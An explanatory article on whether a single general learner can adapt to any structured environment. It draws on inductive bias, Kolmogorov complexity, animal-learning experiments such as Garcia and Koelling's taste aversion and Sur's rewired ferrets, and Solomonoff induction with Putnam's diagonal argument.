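# Can a general learner adapt to any environment, or must minds be matched to particular environments?

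## What it means for a learner to suit an environment

Some researchers hold that a single general learner can adapt to any environment that has regular structure, given enough experience of it. Others hold that every intelligence, including human intelligence, works only in the kind of environment that shaped it, and that the idea of "general" intelligence is therefore confused. François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued for the narrower view in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The question is much older than their exchange and also arises in statistics, psychology and biology. Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that a learner needs some assumptions about its environment, but they disagree about how strong those assumptions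 must be and how much harm wrong ones do.

### Learners and environments

A learner is anything that changes its predictions or actions in response to data, such as a child, a rat, a statistical formula, or a neural network. Its environment is whatever produces the data and responds to the actions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the exchange between the two as a series of turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the learner's situation is. The learner responds with an action, and the next observation and reward follow.

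Their example is a betting game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" wins half the rounds. If the coins lean heavily towards heads, a more observant player would win more than one who always guesses "one". But the observant player still has to infer future tosses from past ones, and the record alone does not justify that inference.

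### Why data alone do not settle a prediction

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, on the rule that the kth number is 2k. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 yields the same four numbers and then 58. Such formulas can be made by adding to 2k any multiple of (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4). That product is zero for the first four values of k, so the first four numbers do not change, and it equals 24 at the fifth. Adding twice the product gives 10 + 48 = 58, and other multiples give any other fifth number. More data do not remove the difficulty, since the same construction works after a hundred numbers with a hundred factors.

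Anyone who predicts 10 therefore relies on something that is not in the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this bias in 1980, and defined it as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the examples, a definition Gordon and Desjardins quote in their survey. It is now usually called inductive bias. Predicting 10 relies on a bias towards simple rules, known as Occam's razor. David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that any defence of such a preference is circular, because the only evidence that past patterns will continue is that they have continued before.

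A prior is an inductive bias expressed as a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses and gives the rule 2k a prior of 0.99 and the long polynomial 0.01. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Both rules make the four observed numbers certain, so the probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01. A fifth number of 58 would refute the rule 2k, however high its prior. But no evidence can raise a prior of zero, so a learner that gives the true hypothesis no probability can never learn it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that every possible hypothesis needs some prior probability, however small.

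### Scoring a predictor

Researchers in this field usually measure how well a predictor suits an environment by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. A nearly certain predictor has a small loss when it is right (about a seventieth of a bit if it gave the outcome a probability of 0.99) and a large loss when it is wrong (6.6 bits if it gave the outcome 0.01). If the predictor gave the outcome a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

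Total loss means little by itself, because some environments are hard for every learner. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and that of a chosen comparison learner on the same data. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.8 loses about 72 bits, while one that always gives 0.5 loses 100, so the second has a regret of about 28 bits relative to the first. If the coin is fair and lands heads 50 times, the 0.5 predictor again loses 100 bits, but the 0.8 predictor loses about 132. Assuming that heads is more likely therefore reduces the loss by about 28 bits with the biased coin and increases it by about 32 with the fair one.

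A third predictor can start without assuming any particular bias and estimate it from the tosses. Laplace's rule of succession does this by setting the probability of heads on the next toss to (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n tosses. It loses about 76 bits on the first coin and 103 on the second, about three bits more than the better fixed guess on each coin. That is a small extra loss for not having to know the coin in advance. But the rule has assumptions too, since it counts heads and ignores their order. It also loses 103 bits on a coin that strictly alternates between tails and heads, although a person would soon predict every toss correctly.

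### Compressible and incompressible data

Log loss also measures length. A standard coding method can turn any predictor's probabilities into an exact encoding of the data, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this encoding needs at most two bits more than the total log loss. A short predictor that predicts the data well therefore provides a short description of them. Data are compressible if they have a description much shorter than themselves.

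Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. In symbols, K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }, where U is the computer that runs the programs. For example, "write 01 fifty times" completely describes one string of 100 bits. If a string instead records a hundred tosses of a fair coin, calling it "a hundred coin tosses" doesn't identify it, because that description fits every other string of that length equally well. Unless the tosses happen to contain a pattern, a program that outputs them has to include them in full.

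The choice of language matters for objects this small. In the programming language Python, the instruction print('01'*50) takes 14 characters, or 112 bits, which is longer than the string it prints. If the string is lengthened to a million bits, the instruction grows by only four characters, whereas the program for a million coin tosses grows by nearly a million bits. Changing the language alters these lengths by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, which stays the same however long the string is.

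Strings like the coin tosses are by far the more common kind. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits but only 2⁹⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 90 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can therefore have a program that saves more than ten bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the general result that at least 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ + 1 strings of length n cannot be shortened by more than c bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* explains that such strings are called patternless because anyone who found a pattern in one could use it to shorten the description.

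Yudkowsky informally calls an environment "low-entropy" when the relation between its future and its past can be described compactly. His example of the opposite, in the MIRI reply, is a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge is unrelated to the ones before it, and where a human being would stop working. A coin that lands heads four times in five is between these extremes. Nobody can predict a given toss with certainty, but a record of many tosses can be compressed to about 72% of its length. Compressible strings are rare, so when someone averages over all possible problems, as the proofs known as no free lunch theorems do, nearly all of those problems are noise.

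### Predicting an environment and acting in it

A weather forecaster who gets tomorrow wrong still sees tomorrow's weather, but someone who acts changes what comes next and doesn't see what another action would have brought. The game with two coins is a prediction problem, even though money is at stake, because the player sees both coins whatever the guess was. Legg and Hutter's second game is not a prediction problem. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player answers "Yes", the questioner hands over the note; if the player answers "No", he keeps it. He then does the same with the next note, and so on. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have answered "No" and survived.

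Legg and Hutter take the game to show that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if that choice fails. The game also shows that a mistake can do more lasting harm in action than in prediction. A predictor with a sensible prior can be wrong on the thirteenth round, lose some bits and revise its beliefs on the fourteenth, but the player does not get a fourteenth round. A guarantee that a learner will predict well in the long run is therefore not a guarantee that it will act well, unless one also assumes that it can recover from its mistakes.

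Learning by acting means giving up some reward, even where no action is fatal. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36. The explorer catches up only at turn 640. Which agent suits the environment better therefore depends on how long the environment lasts. A forecaster who sees every outcome anyway need not face this question.

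### Four meanings of "general"

Much of the argument about general learners goes wrong because people use the word for at least four different claims.

The first condition concerns representation. With the right settings, the architecture can compute any computable function. An ordinary laptop meets this condition if we ignore its memory limits, but nobody calls it a general intelligence for that reason, since someone still has to find the right program. Some very capable systems do not meet the condition. Goldblum and colleagues observe that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not universal computers because they do a bounded amount of computation on each input and have a finite context.

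Convergence is a claim about learning. It holds that, with unlimited data, the learner's predictions come right in any environment that has a regularity to find. In principle brute force will do. List all programs from the shortest upwards, strike out each one that contradicts the data, and predict with the first that remains. If some program generates the data, only finitely many others come before it in the list, and any of these that would go on predicting wrongly will sooner or later make an error and drop out. (Some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all, so nobody could carry out the procedure exactly.)

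Feasible learning means achieving the same success with the data and computation that a real learner has. Brute-force search can't do this even when the programs are short. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen characters of text, but a machine that checked a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to go through all the programs of that length. A learner can therefore be proven to converge and still be useless in practice.

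The most demanding claim, competence everywhere, is that one trained system performs well in every environment without further training. This requires more than the ability to learn, since someone who could learn chess, plumbing or Finnish with reasonable effort may not yet know any of them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, similarly distinguish AI that can learn to do tasks from AI that can already do them. They add that definitions of general intelligence range in scope from literally anything to the important things that humans can do.

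Someone can accept one of these claims and deny the next. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have argued that the human brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, grant for the sake of argument that brains are roughly universal computers. They deny that this makes people general, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The two positions are largely compatible, because the first concerns what brains could do with ample resources, which people don't have. The tiny fraction doesn't prove much by itself, since almost all possible problems have no pattern and defeat every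 learner. The open question is how many of the problems with patterns people can learn with the resources they have.

### Where a learner's assumptions come from

How hard it is for a learner to adapt to an environment depends on what the learner already has when it starts. An engineer may have built in some structure. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so even before training it processes a shape the same way in one corner as in another. Animals get structure from natural selection, and anything that learns gets it from earlier experience.

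Whether a learner started with an assumption or acquired it from data makes no difference to its next prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine someone who expects black and white balls in an urn to be about equally common and then draws ten black ones. We can describe this person as ten draws into an experiment, or as starting a new one with a prior that leans towards black, and the arithmetic is the same.

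Whether the learner can give up the assumption matters more. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which rule possibilities out, from soft preferences, which make them less likely. Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. It might resemble a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, or Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 0.73 but changes with new tosses. If the true frequency of heads is 0.07, a thousand further tosses with 70 heads bring the rule's estimate down to 0.13. Yudkowsky says that which of the two the cortex resembles is an empirical matter.

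Evolved and learned structure are also hard to separate. The human visual cortex develops poorly without visual input in childhood. Yudkowsky explains that light was a constant of the ancestral environment, so genes could come to depend on it, and much of the inherited machinery develops properly only when light arrives. On that account, a child inherits a readiness to learn particular things from a particular kind of world, rather than learning to see from nothing. This complicates any count of how much data a learner needed. A ten-year-old who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 has used four numbers, but also several years of school and a brain with a long evolutionary history. Whether the child counts as a fast learner depends on how much of that background one includes.

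## 1957 to 2000: general problem solvers, expert systems and the learning of animals

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, at the RAND Corporation, wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they intended as a universal problem solver. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it. GPS was the first program to separate its knowledge of a problem from its strategy for solving problems. If the strategy was good enough, a user would only have to describe a new problem for the program to solve it.

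### How GPS worked

GPS's strategy was means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation did not apply to the current state, GPS set a subgoal of reaching a state where it did, and treated the subgoal in the same way.

A trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the program, GPS, solving a short logic exercise: turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". R is on the wrong side, so GPS swaps the two halves of the "and" to get "if not P then Q, and R". The right halves now match, but the left half has an "if" where the target has an "or". GPS tries a rule that only works on "or" statements, then drops it because getting an "or" is no easier than its current goal. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping the halves of the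 "or" then gives the target, "Q or P, and R".

Working from differences saves a great deal of search. If ten operations are possible at every step and a solution takes ten steps, there are ten billion sequences to try, and GPS tried only those that began by reducing some difference. But for each kind of problem, a person had to work out which differences mattered and which operations reduced them, and write this into a table. The method also fails on problems that can only be solved by increasing the differences for a while, as when someone solving a Rubik's cube has to break up a finished side.

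According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, the program could in principle solve any problem that could be written as logical formulas with definite hypotheses and conclusions. It was best suited to proofs in logic and Euclidean geometry. Although it was general in what it could represent, it never solved a real-world problem, because those have far too many possible steps and nobody had a good table for them.

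### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, came to think that the table mattered more than the strategy. From 1965 he worked at Stanford with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan on DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments when it breaks apart. Many structures can share the same formula. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can join up in 75 ways, and 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens in 366,319. Chemists had supplied information about how particular groups of atoms break apart, which let DENDRAL exclude most arrangements without examining them.

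MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It held several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, then this organism is likely". Its reasoning was simple. It took a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would support it, and asked the doctor for any missing facts. Feigenbaum concluded from such programs that expert performance comes mainly from what a system knows about its subject and only slightly from how it reasons. He later called this the knowledge principle.

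The same programs also give some support to the other side. When MYCIN's builders took out the medical rules, a working reasoning program remained, and other researchers added rules about lung disease to it. So one general method served both subjects once it had the right knowledge. The Stanford programs showed that a solver needs knowledge of its domain, but they did not show that someone has to build that knowledge in. A companion program to DENDRAL learned some rules about fragmentation from examples, although chemists had chosen the terms it could use to state them.

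Expert systems were also brittle outside their subject, because they could not detect when their rules did not apply. Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat joked that a medical program might diagnose a rusty old car with measles.

### What rats learn to avoid

Meanwhile, psychologists who studied animal learning had been looking for laws that held for every creature and every signal. Gregory Kimble claimed in 1956, as quoted in a Macmillan textbook, that an experimenter could tie almost anything an animal can do to any stimulus it can perceive. On this view, the choice of animal or task did not matter. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls the view general-process learning theory and explains that it justified looking for universal laws by studying rats that pressed levers and pigeons that pecked keys.

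Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, had trouble applying his methods when they trained animals for amusement parks. A raccoon that had learned to put coins in a box for food began to rub the coins together instead, as raccoons do with food, even though this delayed its reward. The Brelands reported many such cases in 1961. Critics could still object that these were unusual animals in unusual settings, but that objection would not apply to laboratory rats.

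John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation when he noticed that his rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. He suspected that the rats had connected the taste of the plastic with feeling ill. In an experiment he and Robert Koelling published in 1966, rats licked a spout of water sweetened with saccharin, and every lick set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats were then made ill with X-rays or lithium, and others received a shock to the feet. After several trials, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the "bright, noisy" water, while the shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water more.

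The reversal makes the result hard to explain away. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste, and if illness were simply worse than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size but not of a certain taste, while illness made them avoid pellets of a certain taste but not of a certain size.

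Domjan points out that neither experiment had control groups. A shock might make a rat wary of all lights and noises for a while, and illness might make it wary of all tastes, without the rat connecting one event with the other. He and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects occur but are brief. Rats were wary of new lights and noises straight after a shock but not five minutes later, and wary of a new taste 35 minutes after a lithium injection but not six hours later.

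Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment to rule out these effects. Six groups of rats had one trial each, in which licking a spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. Some rats then received lithium, which made them ill, others received a shock, and the controls received a harmless salt injection. The next day, the shocked rats received lithium and the lithium rats received a shock, so all of them had experienced both. On the sixth day, each rat could choose between plain water and a spout that produced its cue. Rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before a shock, and the taste if it had come before illness. Rats that had tasted saccharin before a shock, or seen the light before illness, showed no sign of learning.

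Martin Seligman had already proposed a general account in 1970. He argued that animals are "prepared" to learn some connections, unprepared for others and "contraprepared" for a few, and that the number of trials an animal needs measures how prepared it is. This is close to saying that the animal has a prior. Suppose each pairing of a cue with illness is ten times as likely if the cue predicts illness as if the two merely coincide. A rat that starts with even odds that a taste predicts illness reaches ten to one in favour after a single pairing. If it starts at a thousand to one against a light, it needs four pairings to reach the same odds. Food often makes wild rats ill and flashing lights hardly ever do, so this bias usually saves them from a second dose of poison. In a laboratory where lights did predict illness, they would have to fall ill three more times to learn the connection.

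The bias does not seem to be absolute, since Domjan notes that rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock under very different conditions. It also does not have to come from experience of eating. Gemberling and Domjan reported in 1982 that day-old rats already connected taste with illness and texture with shock.

These experiments refute Kimble's claim that any cue will do, but they do not show that rats have a separate mechanism for learning about poison. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows four to six hours later, which more strongly suggests a separate mechanism, since Domjan says no other kind of learning works over such a long delay. Still, a single learning rule could produce the same behaviour if it started with different odds for different cues and delays.

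### The case for specialised modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that minds do need separate mechanisms. According to Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, a mind that contained only general mechanisms could not have evolved, because it could not have kept our ancestors alive. By a general mechanism they mean one that applies the same procedures to spiders, speech and mothers, and starts with no knowledge particular to any of them. Natural selection could respond only to problems that Pleistocene hunter-gatherers actually met, so it had no reason to produce a mind suited to a wider range. (LeCun has more recently made a similar claim, that evolution made humans specialists.)

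They expect a separate mechanism wherever two problems need different solutions, just as the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons. Vervet monkeys, for instance, climb a tree to escape a leopard but dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and they have a different alarm call for each. One mechanism can learn several responses, though, even if a single call for every predator would be useless. Young vervets seem to start with a rough category and refine it by learning, since they give the eagle call to harmless birds and even falling leaves before they become more selective.

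Cosmides and Tooby's first argument against a wholly general mind is that it could not tell success from failure. Learning by trial and error requires a definition of error, and they say that no single definition fits every domain. Avoiding sex with relatives helps an animal pass on its genes, for example, but failing to help them has the opposite effect. The argument implies that evolution has to supply some specific motives, such as hunger, disgust and fear, but not that each motive needs its own way of learning. Nausea and pain are different signals, but the same learning process could in principle use both. In Legg and Hutter's account of a general agent, the reward comes from outside, and the agent's generality lies in how it learns to get more of it.

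The argument is better when it concerns facts that nobody can observe in one lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby use the example of biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is their degree of relatedness (1/2 for full siblings). Suppose that if a woman helped her brother, she would have three fewer surviving children and he would have four more. By Hamilton's rule she should refuse, because three is more than half of four. But her brother's genes do better if she helps whenever half her cost is less than his benefit, and their mother's do better whenever the cost is less than the benefit, so both will encourage her to help. She never sees the effect on later generations, and the people around her teach her the wrong rule. Natural selection can still produce the right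 one because it acts on the results over thousands of generations.

Some knowledge must therefore be inherited, including knowledge of dangers that kill on the first mistake, though it may be enough to inherit a bias toward learning it. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed in 1989 that monkeys raised in a laboratory learned to fear toy snakes after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to them with fear. Monkeys that watched videos edited to show the same fear of flowers did not learn to fear flowers. Like Garcia's rats, these monkeys learned from experience, but they learned some things much more readily than others.

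Cosmides and Tooby's remaining argument is combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. They say that a system with no knowledge of a domain must evaluate every alternative it can define, and would never finish in time. The difficulties of GPS give this some support, but general assumptions can also shorten a search. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. If each switch affects the result independently, one can flip them one at a time, keep every change that helps, and find the best setting in about twenty trials. This assumption is general because it describes only the problem's structure, and could apply whether the switches control a radio or a diet. It fails when the switches interact, so a learner that relies on it is still suited to only some environments.

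Natural selection is an awkward case for the argument. It uses the same procedure everywhere, with nothing specific to optics or chemistry, yet it produced both eyes and livers. It needed millions of lives to do this, far more than any individual has. Cosmides and Tooby have shown only that an animal without inherited content would learn too slowly to survive. They accept that some mechanisms may be general, provided that specialised ones surround them.

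Part of the later dispute is about what "domain" and "module" mean. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* complains that psychologists seldom give a principled definition of a domain. *Modularity in cognition* defends the evolutionary psychologists by saying that they use "module" to mean only a part with a specialised function, while their critics have in mind the philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules, which are fast, automatic and closed to outside information. The broader definition makes the evolutionary psychologists' claim easier to defend, but it also removes much of the conflict with general learning, because a part with a specialised function, such as memory, can be used for every subject.

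*The Evolution of the Human Mind* objects that it is implausible that what looks like general intelligence is a large collection of separate skills. Cosmides and Tooby answer that people play chess and do college statistics with a patchwork of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, and mostly do them badly. Yet people who study chess or statistics improve a great deal, even though no hunter-gatherer needed either. Many researchers who take an evolutionary view of behaviour now reject this degree of specialisation while accepting Cosmides and Tooby's account of natural selection.

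### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If evolution fixes what each part of the brain does, a part that normally handles sound should be of little use for sight. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in ferrets. On the day after the animals were born, the researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes signals about sound to the auditory cortex, so the ferrets grew up with an auditory cortex that received signals from the eye.

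Cells in the rewired auditory cortex came to behave much like those in normal visual cortex. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, found cells that responded to lines at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction, in about the usual proportions. The cells responded more weakly than normal, however, and to larger patches of the visual field. In normal visual cortex, cells that prefer similar angles lie together, and in places all the angles are arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found such a map in the rewired cortex, but with about a quarter of the normal density of pinwheels.

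None of this showed what the animals experienced, so Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur published a behavioural test in 2000. They rewired only one half of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how they trained ferrets to go left when a light appeared on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. They then showed the ferrets a light that only the rewired half could detect. A ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also tell apart stripes with different spacing, although they could not see stripes as fine as a normal ferret can.

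Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, describe how researchers checked that the ferrets were using the rewired auditory cortex to respond to light. Destroying the normal visual pathway on the rewired side made little difference to the ferrets' performance. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to light but still responded to sound.

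Pallas's laboratory at Georgia State University later found that the rewiring had impaired the hearing that remained in that cortex. Sur was cautious about medical uses. Bioprocess Online (2000) quoted him as saying that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

Makin and Krakauer accept the experiment but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They argue that noticing a light requires only detecting a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway, and the test did not show that the ferrets used their new cells for angles. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart, which takes more than detecting light, but they did so by the spacing of the stripes rather than their angle. Makin and Krakauer also quote a suggestion by Sur's group that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

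That suggestion counts against a strict division of the cortex into organs as different as heart and liver. It gives less support to the idea that the cortex can learn anything. Sight and hearing are similar in that neighbouring points on the retina, like neighbouring pitches in the ear, tend to be active together. The ferrets also had normal eyes, in a world those eyes had evolved to see. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a brain that receives signals unlike any its ancestors had, a case that Chollet later raised by imagining a human brain in the body of an octopus. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the result would have been the same if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

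Genes partly shape the cortex before any input arrives. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* explains that the cortex begins as a sheet with common features throughout, chemical signals then mark out its regions, and nerve activity helps shape the finer detail within each.

Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, which suggests that young cortex cannot take on every task. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose language areas in the left half of the brain go on to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. But those areas are already active during language in healthy people, so in these children they are probably doing more of what they already did.

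## 1963 to 1978: a predictor for every computable pattern

While psychologists were studying what animals can learn, a few philosophers and mathematicians asked whether anyone could write down a completely general learner. Rudolf Carnap had spent years on an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable rule could detect every computable pattern. A year later Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, described a method that detects them all, although no computer can run it. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced what we now call Kolmogorov complexity as an auxiliary concept for this method.

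### How the predictor works

Solomonoff's method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts with every program that fits the data, whereas a brute-force learner uses only the shortest. Each program starts with a weight of two to the power of minus its length in bits, so an extra bit halves its weight. The method drops any program that the data contradict. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 0.

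Suppose the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and there are only five programs, with made-up lengths:

| Output | Length | Starting weight | First wrong bit if the data keep alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | 3 bits | 64/512 | second |
| 1 for ever | 3 bits | 64/512 | first |
| 01 repeated | 5 bits | 16/512 | none |
| 011 repeated | 6 bits | 8/512 | third |
| 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 bits | 1/512 | fifth |

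After four bits, only "01 repeated" and "0101, then 1 for ever" are left. Both fit the data equally well, but the second, which stores the data, takes four more bits to write, so the first has 16 times its weight. The predictor therefore gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, that the next bit is 0. If it is, only the alternating program is left.

If we use all possible programs instead of these five, the total weight for a string x is M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. We include only programs that need all their bits to produce x, to avoid counting a program again with useless bits added at the end. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Because some programs print x and then nothing more, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, so people usually rescale them.

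Rathmanner and Hutter derive the greater weight of shorter programs from treating all programs alike. If all 1,024 strings of ten bits have equal weight, a five-bit program, which can be padded out to ten bits in 32 ways, receives 32/1,024, or 1/32. A nine-bit program can be padded out in only two ways, so it receives 2/1,024, or 1/512. These are the same weights as in the table. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the computer prints x when someone chooses each bit of its program by tossing a coin.

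The method also covers sources that involve chance. A program that copies the remaining coin tosses to its output behaves like a fair coin, and longer programs can turn the tosses into other kinds of randomness. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that mixing all programs is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to mixing all computable sources and weighting each by two to the power of minus its complexity.

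### The convergence theorem

In the example with five programs, the predictor gave probabilities of about 58%, 28%, 68%, 100% and 94% to the bits that actually came. Its total log loss is 3.3 bits, and it loses nothing after that because only the alternating program is left. We could have known this limit in advance, because the alternating program began with 16/153 of the total weight, each bit of loss doubles its share, and no share can exceed one.

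The same reasoning works for any computable source. If the source has complexity K, its starting weight is 2^(−K), so the mixture gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the source gives them. The mixture's regret relative to a predictor that uses the source's own probabilities is therefore at most K bits, however long the data continue.

In 1978, Solomonoff published a bound on the errors in the predicted probabilities. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the source's true probability. For a binary source, the expected sum of the squared errors over all time is at most K × ln 2 / 2. (Rathmanner and Hutter give K ln 2 plus a constant, because they add up the squared errors for both symbols.) Solomonoff's bound follows from the limit on regret, because the expected regret at each step, in natural logarithms, is at least twice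 the squared error. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the forecast is 0.5, the expected regret is 0.19 per toss and twice the squared error is 0.18.

For a source of 100 bits, the limit is about 35. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of predictions that are wrong by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500, out of an infinite number. If the source is a fair coin, the predictor learns to give each side a probability close to one half, though it cannot learn to predict how each toss will land.

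The theorem does not limit the error of any particular prediction. A source that prints 0 a million billion times and then switches to 1 has a short program, so the predictor's total error is small, but it will almost certainly fail to predict the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after a run of n ones, the probability the predictor gives to a 0 depends on how simple the number n is, because a program that switches at a simple number is short. The predictor therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny.

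The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning or fast prediction. A source can be so complex that K exceeds the amount of data a learner will ever see, and the theorem does not account for the time needed to compute a prediction. It covers only prediction; later work extended the method to agents, whose mistakes can be irreversible.

The theorem's one assumption about the environment is that its probabilities are computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this very weak, because the known laws of physics are precise rules that a computer with a source of random bits could follow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that this is still an assumption and is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the same limits as statisticians.

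Another version of the guarantee does not need this assumption. On any sequence, the mixture's regret relative to a given computable predictor is at most the number of bits in that predictor's weight. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule of succession can still estimate it, and since the rule has a short program, the mixture loses only a few bits more than the rule does. So the mixture does well wherever any computable method does well, which is about as much as anyone could ask of a general predictor.

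### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam required a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, which can be built from the predictor itself. The infinite sequence begins with a 0. Each later bit depends on the probability that the predictor, run on the bits so far, gives to a 1. If that probability is below one half, the next bit is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. The predictor therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so after the first bit it loses at least one bit at every step. The sequence is computable because the predictor is computable and the rest of the procedure takes a few lines of code. Someone who had the procedure could predict every bit with certainty.

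The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on defeats Laplace's rule. After a 0, the rule gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1. After 0, 1 the probability is exactly 1/2, so the next bit is 0. After 0, 1, 0 it is 2/5, so the next bit is 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an even simpler case of a predictor that always gives a probability of 1/2, which fails forever on a string of zeros.

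Adding a check for alternation would make Laplace's rule a better predictor, but it would still fail on some other sequence, and so would every later repair. The proof doesn't establish how often a predictor will meet such a sequence. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce one deliberately, but there is no obvious reason why the weather would. Still, the sequences that cause failure can be simple, since alternation is one of the simplest patterns.

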